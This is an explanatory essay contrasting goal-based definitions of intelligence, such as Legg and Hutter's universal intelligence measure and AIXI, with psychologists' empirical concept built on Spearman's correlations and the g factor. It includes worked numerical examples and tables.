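# Goal-based and empirical definitions of intelligence, and the assumption of universal, optimal performance

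## What are the two ways of defining intelligence?

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but most attempts to define it take one of two approaches. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a *goal-based definition*. They define intelligence as success at reaching goals, usually across many environments, and they fix that definition before they study any particular mind. Psychologists who build mental tests have mostly developed an *empirical concept of intelligence*. They measured what people can do, found that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and based their concept on that pattern.

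The two ways of defining intelligence lead to different conclusions about a bacterium. *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, moves by rotating its flagella, the whip-like threads on its surface. Rotating them one way drives the cell forward in a straight line, and rotating them the other way makes it tumble. The cell swims longer and tumbles less when it senses that glucose is getting denser, and does the opposite when glucose is thinning out, so on the whole it moves towards food. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this example and defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. By that standard *E. coli* is somewhat intelligent, though Russell would give it little credit if it swam and tumbled on a fixed schedule regardless of the glucose. He doesn't discount its behaviour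 because the routine evolved and is encoded in its genes, since the basic design of the human brain also evolved, and in both cases evolution produced a mechanism whose behaviour depends on what the organism perceives.

Intelligence tests cannot give *E. coli* a score, even zero, because an IQ score ranks a person relative to a group of other people. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring was cautious even about animals that learn a maze or open a puzzle-box. He wrote that such an animal has shown some special ability, but that the maze does not count as an intelligence test until someone has observed a correlation between it and intelligence. It is hard to see what one would correlate for a bacterium.

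### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

The goal-based approach uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a bacterium or a chess program. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far.

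Goals are more awkward, because the agent has to find out what its goal is. One can tell a person what to do, but explaining a task to a dog rarely works, so trainers use treats. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) extended this method to agents of every kind. The environment sends a number, called the *reward*, with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The environment can give reward for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so this single goal can cover many different tasks. Legg and Hutter admit that one cannot tell from a low score whether the task was beyond the agent or the agent never worked out what the task was.

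Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. Both are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing apparatus is the environment, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every round, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the player should guess "two". An agent that doesn't know about the bias in advance can still keep count of the outcomes and change its guess. Legg and Hutter want a definition of intelligence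 that gives credit for this sort of learning.

*E. coli* fits the scheme only if someone supplies the goal. Russell assumes that it wants glucose. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring. So a goal-based judgment of intelligence depends a good deal on who picks the goal, and on whether the system has one at all. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, asked in 2016 whether a thermostat has a goal. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on Sutton's essay, Sutton draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to answer that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through the outcomes it brings about than through its mechanism. The people who live in a house do best to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while the technician repairing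 it does better to think about its parts. This answer is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on an observer, and the definition's main attraction was that it didn't need one.

### Before observation or after it

Philosophers call a claim *a priori* if it does not rest on observation. Physicists define speed this way, as distance over time, and can then ask how fast anything moves, including a comet. The concept of athletic ability, however, comes from observation. A coach notices that children who sprint well also tend to jump and throw well, and finds a word for whatever those children have in common. The word would have been of little use if the good sprinters had turned out to be no better than anyone else at jumping, and it can't be applied to a comet.

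A goal-based definition of intelligence is supposed to work like the definition of speed. Experiments can measure how much intelligence a thing has under that definition, but they cannot refute the definition itself. Data can, by contrast, refute an empirical concept of intelligence, which at first applies only to the population that supplied the data.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman gave the empirical approach its method. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, criticized his colleagues for taking their lists of mental "faculties" from an older, discredited psychology and adjusting them by introspection. He proposed measuring correlations instead. At a preparatory school for boys, he compared the pupils' ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. All fifteen pairs correlated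 positively, from 0.40 for music and tones to 0.83 for classics and French, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman provisionally called the common element "General Intelligence". This idea developed into the *g factor*, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the shared variation in people's scores on different mental tests.

Testing then spread much faster than agreement about what the tests measured. Intelligence tests first came into wide use during the First World War, when the American army adopted them, according to History Matters, a teaching site on American history. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the army tests in six essays for *The New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine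 molecules, but that an intelligence test is not that sort of measure.

Boring's article appeared in the same magazine the next year, though he noted that it was not a reply to Lippmann's latest series. It is remembered for the line "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring was making a modest proposal, though the line looks like a dodge out of context. He called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed them to extend it. He also made clear how much it leaves out. Competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and he saw no reason to doubt their value as surgeons.

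Early definitions in AI also referred to people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy, who named the field, wrote of making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky's definition was similar. McCarthy later gave lay readers a definition that relies less on comparison with people. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which people, many animals and some machines have in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" presumably excludes other things that help achieve goals, such as strong arms or money. In an interview in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does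 them. Yet McCarthy answered "Not yet" when the imagined questioner in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* asked for a solid definition that does not relate intelligence to human intelligence.

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They formalize this definition as *universal intelligence*, a measure that adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

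### How each side borrows from the other

The contrast between the two approaches is real, but neither side has kept to its own route.

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on existing ones. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they list about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features kept recurring: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Their definition combines these features. In *Universal Intelligence*, they reach the same definition from just ten expert definitions, all of human intelligence, although they mean it to cover any possible machine.

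Some psychologists on the list were already close to a goal-based view. Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's society and culture. The labels also overlap, since one of the AI researchers on the list describes doing well at a broad range of tasks as an "empirical definition" of intelligence.

Other definitions in the survey do not fit Legg and Hutter's summary. One, a statement signed by 52 experts, describes intelligence as a general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat these capacities as causes of success at goals and use "intelligence" only for the success itself, which other capacities that humans lack might also produce. This is a substantive choice that the survey did not require. A collection of definitions is also much stronger evidence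 about how experts use a word than about minds.

Test makers have never started from observation alone. Spearman said that he would make no a priori assumptions about which mental activities deserve the name of intelligence, but in the next sentence he restricted himself to abilities with a "prima facie" claim to it. He settled on four: rank in school, rank in school corrected for age, the impression a child made on teachers, and common sense out of school, for which he asked the oldest child in the village group to rank her comrades. Choosing these four required a judgment about what was relevant to intelligence. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone was more open about his starting point. In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he began with intelligence "as judged in every-day life" and broke it into components.

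Prior ideas about intelligence also shape the answer keys. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that passes through those four numbers and continues with 58. Test makers mark 58 wrong because they believe intelligent people prefer the simpler pattern, a belief they did not get from test scores.

The two definitions still differ in what evidence could undermine them. If Spearman's correlations had been near zero, he would have had no general intelligence to name. The same result would not have undermined Legg and Hutter's definition, because an agent could reach goals in many environments using a set of unrelated skills.

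### Does "a wide range" mean "everywhere, and perfectly"?

Goal-based definitions of intelligence, such as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", may implicitly make universal, optimal performance the standard. On this reading, the ideal agent does as well as possible in every environment, and actual minds are intelligent to the extent that they approach that ideal.

The text gives the suspicion some support. Most of the ten definitions from which *Universal Intelligence* starts are undemanding about the level of performance. One requires adapting "adequately" to new situations, and two others require dealing with or adapting to the environment "effectively". None requires the best possible result. Legg and Hutter introduce that standard themselves when they sum up, writing that the individual should learn "so as to perform as well as possible" over a wide range of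 environments. In the formal version they widen the range to every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, because they want the space of environments to be as large as possible. The order of invention also supports the suspicion. Hutter had earlier designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that he proved optimal in a certain sense, together with an ordering of agents that ranks AIXI highest, and the intelligence measure derives from that ordering.

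Still, a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The informal definition contains no superlative. It concerns how much of an ability an agent has, and someone could accept it while holding that humans are intelligent because they cope with many environments, even though they fail in plenty of others. The suspicion would count against the definition only if something more were true. Perhaps no agent could meet the ideal, so the scale has no coherent top. Or perhaps people who use the definition move from "reaches more goals in more places" to "reaches any goal anywhere" without noticing.

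Some researchers now openly adopt the perfect standard. The computer scientist Hector Zenil of King's College London led a team that published a new test for AI in *Nature Communications*. Interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defined superintelligence as being "flawless" at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Most writers require only that a superintelligence greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. Zenil thinks most current tests are modeled on human intelligence, and he wanted one that was not. Some newer language models did worse than older ones on his team's test, even though, according to the same article, an amateur had recently used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem.

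In 2026 a commentary in *Nature* rejected perfection as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent at a wide range of tasks. Its criterion, quoted by Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, with paradigm cases determining what is sufficient. The commentary judged machines by the standard people use for one another and concluded that language models already have general intelligence. Salvaggio disagrees. He argues that engineers built these systems to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so judging them by those signs is circular.

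Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also reject the conclusion, appealing to Legg and Hutter. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high benchmark scores do not demonstrate this. They may be right about the benchmarks. But Legg and Hutter's definition ranks agents from less to more intelligent without setting a threshold for general intelligence. Anyone who uses it to argue that a language model falls short of general intelligence needs a threshold from another source, most obviously human performance.

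## How does the goal-based definition turn success into a number?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Little of this follows from the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so Legg and Hutter had to make several choices, and some of them affect which agents score highest.

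### From a stream of rewards to a score

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Given everything that has happened so far, the agent's policy (π) assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the environment (μ) assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The set-up doesn't specify how the agent picks its actions, so π could describe a learning program or a person pushing buttons.

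Each reward is a number from 0 to 1. Telling the agent to collect as much reward as it can doesn't specify how to compare reward now with reward later. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another agent explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads 90 to 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and the explorer leads from then on.

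Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks the further off the reward is. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds away and about 0.004 a hundred rounds away. An agent that maximises the sum of these discounted rewards has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this approach because any fixed horizon is too short for some task, and because they wanted a single definition with no adjustable setting.

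The goal-based definition admits only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's *value* in an environment, V(π, μ), is then the total reward it can expect there, which always lies between 0 and 1. Each environment determines how the size of a reward depends on when it arrives. One of the paper's examples is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings none until the agent slides down a round later, and all rewards halve with every round. An agent that looks one round ahead will rest, while one that looks two rounds ahead will climb and collect over five times as much.

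The cap doesn't settle how much early reward counts relative to late reward. The two-coin game breaks the cap because it pays up to a dollar a round forever, so its payments have to change. Suppose a correct guess earns half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. The total can never pass a dollar, but seven-eighths of the money is at stake in the first three rounds, before anyone could tell that the coins were biased. Learning matters more if the payments shrink more slowly. Legg and Hutter's measure includes every payment schedule that a program can describe and that stays under the cap, so the balance between early and late reward depends on how much weight each environment gets.

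### The goal is part of the environment

Since the agent only pursues reward, any more specific goal is part of the environment, as its rule for giving rewards. Chess that rewards winning and chess that rewards losing are different environments, even though the board and legal moves are the same. A sum over environments can therefore also be a sum over goals.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, admit that having the environment supply the reward is a simplification. The universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But a perfect agent with full control of its own reward would give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They think the most accurate model would have a separate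 goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but they made this system part of the environment for convenience.

The measure therefore reflects only how well a system pursues the reward its environment provides. A system that ignored this reward and had its own goals would tend to score badly, however skilfully it pursued them.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that an intelligence restricted to given goals can't be fully general, because general intelligence begins with working out which problems to solve. They add that a "universal goal" would not help, since any actions that served one part of it would harm another. This second point doesn't seem to apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't require an agent to pursue all goals at once. The main objection is harder to dismiss, because an agent that is good at finding worthwhile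 problems gets credit for that skill only in environments that happen to reward it.

### Which environments count, and for how much

The formula sums over a class of environments called E, which contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward stays under the cap. Legg and Hutter left out the other mathematically possible environments because many have no finite description and most have little structure for an agent to learn. E still includes environments that involve chance. A very short program can assign heads and tails a probability of one half each, even though no program can reliably predict a series of coin tosses.

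The informal definition doesn't require this choice. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that the formula still works as a measure of intelligence when it sums over a narrower set of environments, such as board games alone or the situations that mammals meet.

E is infinite, so it is impossible to give every environment the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that has seen only part of its environment has to guess at the rest, and they want to reward agents, on average, for making the simplest guess. That guess can still be wrong in a particular environment. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. By the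 thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A player who missed the pattern might say no and live, but Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer.

They measure simplicity by *description complexity* (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. K depends somewhat on which computer runs the programs (the reference machine), and no algorithm can compute K in general.

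An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of K halves it. Legg and Hutter halve it because a bit has two possible states, so adding one makes any particular program half as likely to come up by chance. This is a natural choice, but Occam's razor doesn't require it. Dividing the weight by four for each bit would also favour simple environments, and would give complex ones even less weight. The weight also doesn't depend on how hard it is to do well in the environment, since a very complex environment can give full reward whatever the agent does.

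### The formula and a small example

Putting these parts together gives the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the sum of the agent's values across all environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight. The weights sum to at most 1 because of how the reference machine encodes programs, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

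Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and poorly in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Weighted | Generalist's value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
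| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| **Total** | | | **0.278** | | **0.244** |

The specialist ranks higher, though most people would probably say the generalist is better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. The simplest environment has eight times the weight of the most complex one, and the generalist would need to score nearly 0.69 everywhere to overtake the specialist. With equal weights, the generalist would win, averaging 0.6 against 0.43. It would also win with the original weights if the specialist scored 0.1 in the 2-bit environment and 1.0 in the 5-bit one, because the specialist's total would then fall to about 0.08.

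Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores low on this measure because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the most promising action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue that an agent's score generally rises if it remembers two rounds instead of one, or if it plans two rounds ahead.

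These rankings seem right, and the full class E spreads the weight over far more than three environments, so perfection in one usually counts for less than in the example. But the formula has no separate term for breadth, which raises the score only to the extent that it increases the weighted reward.

### AIXI and where optimality comes in

The definition of an agent's score doesn't refer to an ideal agent, because V is the agent's expected reward rather than a fraction of what an ideal agent would get. Optimality comes up only when we ask which policy has the highest Υ. That policy is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent.

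AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as possible, with a weight of 2^(−K). After each round it shifts weight towards the environments that made the actual observations and rewards likely. It then calculates the probability of every way the interaction could continue and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry this out, because K is incomputable.

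Legg and Hutter combine all the environments into a single mixture, ξ, in which each has its usual weight. An agent's universal intelligence equals its value in this mixture, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture, where it has to act without knowing which environment it is in.

This is a weaker claim than doing best in every environment. If AIXI faced the 5-bit environment from the example, it would begin by giving more weight to the 2-bit one, and an agent built for the 5-bit environment might well beat it. Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent may fall short of the best in every environment, especially while it is still learning. But they cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could do so. So AIXI, at the top of the scale, is optimal in a qualified sense, and an agent can have a respectable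 score without being optimal in any environment.

### Legg and Hutter's replies to their critics

By 2007 Legg and Hutter had presented the idea at several conferences. Some critics thought it was obviously wrong but couldn't explain why. Others thought it was obviously right but little more than a description of reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter reply that nobody had combined the parts in this way before, and that the equation needs an argument that it describes intelligence.

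A more substantial objection is that the real universe might not be computable, in which case E would leave out the environment that matters most. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law is incomputable, including those of quantum theory. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary one could compute the same things with enough time. Even if physicists discovered an incomputable process, computable models would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that could cope with computable environments would most likely cope with the real one.

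Other critics appealed to the no free lunch theorem, the result that all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter replied that they don't average evenly. They conceded that if somebody proved a similar limit on computable agents under their own weighting, it would suggest their definition was too broad, but they knew of no such result.

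Legg and Hutter also discuss two arguments against judging a mind by its behaviour. Ned Block described a machine that could pass for an intelligent conversationalist by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They take the same view of consciousness and emotion. If these make a measurable difference to performance, Υ already reflects it, and if they don't, they are irrelevant to building powerful machines. This position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Block's table is a counterexample, because it assumes the definition in dispute.

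### Goertzel's version

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve "complex goals in complex environments". Weinbaum and Veitas see this as a slight variation on Legg and Hutter's definition, with the same foundations but more emphasis on the real world. The two definitions can give different scores, though, because Goertzel treats goals and environments separately and weights them by their relevance to the setting in question, while Legg and Hutter use simplicity alone. If the 2-bit, 3-bit and 5-bit environments had relevance weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, with one goal in each, the generalist would still score 0.6, but the specialist would drop to 0.21.

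This gets closer to what people usually want from an intelligent system, but someone has to decide what is relevant. The weights for a hospital robot would differ from those for a Mars rover, so the same two agents might rank differently. Legg and Hutter's formula also requires some such decisions. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) observe that one could use a reference machine that closely resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in reality. That would bring the formula close to Goertzel's.

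### Attempts to measure it

For their own test, Legg and Veness used a very simple reference machine. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols. Any particular short program comes up more often than any particular long one, so a plain average over the sample gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to compute K. This saves a lot of computation. In an earlier test by other researchers, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running over two trillion programs.

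They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond in a round, and about 90% stayed within that limit. They reversed the rewards in half of the programs so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They dropped the cap on total reward, because there is no practical way to tell whether a program stays within it, and used runs of a fixed length instead.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, all but one of them on 10,000 sampled programs. On runs of 100,000 rounds, the ranking matched their expectations. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action was second lowest. Three variants of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, ranked above these. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and did not rank first on shorter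 runs. Its score rose when it did more planning before each move. Small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, made little difference to the results.

This is decent evidence that the formula can lead to a workable test, but much weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence. Legg and Veness chose agents whose ranking they could predict, and they accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct". Many of the environments also gave the agents little opportunity to show intelligence. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness did not find the very shortest ones interesting, though many programs looked incomprehensible by the time they reached 30 symbols.

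Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a related test on people. They recruited 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and gave each person seven environments, which appeared on screen as three to nine coloured squares. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around the squares in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, but both had neutral symbols and the participants didn't know which was which. At each step a participant could stay put or move to a connected square. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, with 350 steps across all seven. They then gave a Q-learning program the same tests.

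Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average. The program averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.506). Both tended to earn lower rewards when the pattern was more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

Insa-Cabrera et al. concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that the program was as intelligent as their colleagues. They say they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, takes it for granted that humans are far superior to the program and that no test is needed to show it. When the number conflicted with their existing judgment, the researchers kept the judgment, which is a bit awkward for a project that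 set out to measure intelligence without being human-centred. Someone who really fixed the definition in advance could accept the tie. Legg and Hutter had been more open to such a result. They suggested in 2007 that humans might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

There are also more ordinary reasons to distrust the result. The sample was small, and the researchers had tuned the program by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each. Most participants told Insa Cabrera that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and the coloured squares had distracted them. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also object that the researchers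 did not draw the environments from the full range of possible programs, so the test differs a good deal from universal intelligence.

Insa Cabrera puts much of the blame on the weighting. Simple environments come up so often that there is almost no chance of drawing one that requires higher cognitive abilities, such as cooperating with others or applying lessons from earlier problems. Adding complexity alone might not have helped the people, who found the longer patterns hard to memorise. He would prefer environments where knowledge builds up and other agents react. This criticism is reasonable, but choosing environments because humans do well in them would give up some of the neutrality that made the formula attractive.

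The following year, the same group continued with another test in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012). They complain that every psychological test in practical use lacks a mathematical foundation or can't be applied to every kind of system, and that most have both faults. Zenil's recent test for language models covers only part of what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure, because it doesn't measure how much reward a model can collect by acting.

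## How do psychologists derive a concept of intelligence from test results?

Psychologists call the positive correlations between different mental tests the *positive manifold*. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, they have replicated the pattern many times across cultures and populations. Practising one skill takes time away from others, so the correlations could have been negative, with people who are good at mathematics being worse than average at languages.

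### Spearman's schoolboys

The data Spearman published in 1904 came from only a few dozen pupils, but they show how the reasoning works. At the preparatory school, he played 48 pairs of tones on a single-stringed instrument, and the boys wrote down which tone in each pair was higher. He measured their ability in four school subjects by their examination results, adjusted for age, and also obtained a ranking of their musical talent. The correlations between the boys' ranks were as follows.

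| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Maths** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| **Music** | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

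Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with telling two tones apart, which is odd if musical talent depends mainly on a good ear. The figures in the table also never rise as one reads down a column, except that mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. Spearman called this order a hierarchy and supposed that every subject depends on one common thing to a different degree. In his account, classics depends on it heavily and so correlates strongly with everything else, while music depends on it less.

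Inaccurate measurements of two things correlate less strongly than the things themselves, so Spearman worked out a correction based on how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree. For 24 children at a village school, he had estimates of intelligence and results from tests of how finely they could distinguish tones, shades and weights. The estimates and the test results correlated at only 0.38 on average, but the correction raised this to about 1. He concluded that whatever the estimates of intelligence had in common was identical to whatever the sensory tests had in common.

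To check the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to the expected 1.00. This supports the arithmetic, but 24 children are weak evidence that two things are identical, and he had only one set of measurements for each sense.

### How to extract a factor

A *factor* is an unobserved quantity that accounts for correlations between observed ones. The simplest model assumes that each test score has one part that reflects g, the factor common to all the tests, and another that is specific to that test and unrelated to anything else. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. Since two tests share only g, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

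Suppose that a large group of people take three tests. Vocabulary correlates with number puzzles at 0.56 and with a memory test at 0.48, and the puzzles correlate with the memory test at 0.42. Call the three loadings *a*, *b* and *c*. Then

- *a* × *b* = 0.56
- *a* × *c* = 0.48
- *b* × *c* = 0.42

Multiplying the first two lines together and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so vocabulary has a loading of 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for the puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for the puzzles and 36% for memory. The average here is about 50%, and in real sets of tests g typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

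Three tests are too few to check whether a single factor is the right model, because most sets of three positive correlations will yield some set of loadings. With four tests, one can check by splitting them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and multiplying the two pairs' correlations. If there is only one factor, the three products should be equal, since each is the product of all four loadings. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These are close, but the third is low enough to suggest that one factor may not fully explain the correlations.

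### What g leaves out

If everybody scored 20 points higher on all three tests, pupils who had 40, 50 and 60 on the vocabulary test would have 60, 70 and 80. The average would rise from 50 to 70, but the pupils would still be 10 below it, level with it and 10 above it. Correlations depend only on such deviations, so neither the correlations nor the loadings would change. Spearman's calculations were even less sensitive to the general level of the scores, because he replaced them with ranks.

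The general factor, g, describes differences within a population and doesn't measure how capable the population is overall. A class of gifted mathematicians and a class of struggling beginners could produce the same factor loadings. If every member of the population were equally brilliant, there would be no differences for a factor to explain, and g would disappear from the data.

For the same reason, g leaves out whatever everyone shares. All the boys at the preparatory school could understand speech, and the school could not have taught them anything if they couldn't. But an ability they all had to the same degree would not contribute to any correlation between their marks, however much they relied on it. Finding a factor in a population also doesn't show that each member has a part that corresponds to it. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, bigger gardens and better kitchens than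 small ones, because rich people pay for all three. One could extract a general factor of house quality from these correlations, even though no single part of a house corresponds to it.

Correlations also depend on who is in the group, so a correlation that seems to show how mental abilities are related may instead reflect the mix of people tested. Spearman tested the hearing of 36 younger children at the village school and found that the ones whom teachers considered brighter tended to be worse at distinguishing tones. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation was −0.39. But age was related to both the teachers' judgments and the children's hearing, and when he removed its influence, the correlation became +0.41. He warned that the group was too small for either figure to mean much.

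The common factor also depends on which tests are used. If nine out of ten tests involve vocabulary, the factor will mostly reflect vocabulary. Psychologists reduce this bias by using varied tests, though deciding what counts as varied takes some judgment.

### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman noticed that one factor wasn't always enough. He compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French exercise, and the element common to the Latin exercises correlated with the element common to the French ones at 0.86, even after correction. He calculated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. He thought these specific overlaps occurred only between very similar activities. Later researchers found many more of them and added *group factors*, each of which accounts for the correlations within one family of tests.

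In 1993, the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets of test scores, school marks and ratings of competence, and arranged the factors in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, each covering closely similar tasks. He derived the middle layer, made up of broad abilities, from the correlations among narrow abilities, and the top layer, a single general factor, from the correlations among broad abilities. Both steps repeat the calculation with the three tests, using factors in place of test scores.

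Two of the broad abilities in Carroll's scheme date from the 1940s, when the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised intelligence*, which draws on what a person has learned. Completing a pattern of abstract shapes relies mainly on fluid intelligence, and defining an uncommon word relies mainly on crystallised intelligence. Cattell's student John Horn added other broad abilities.

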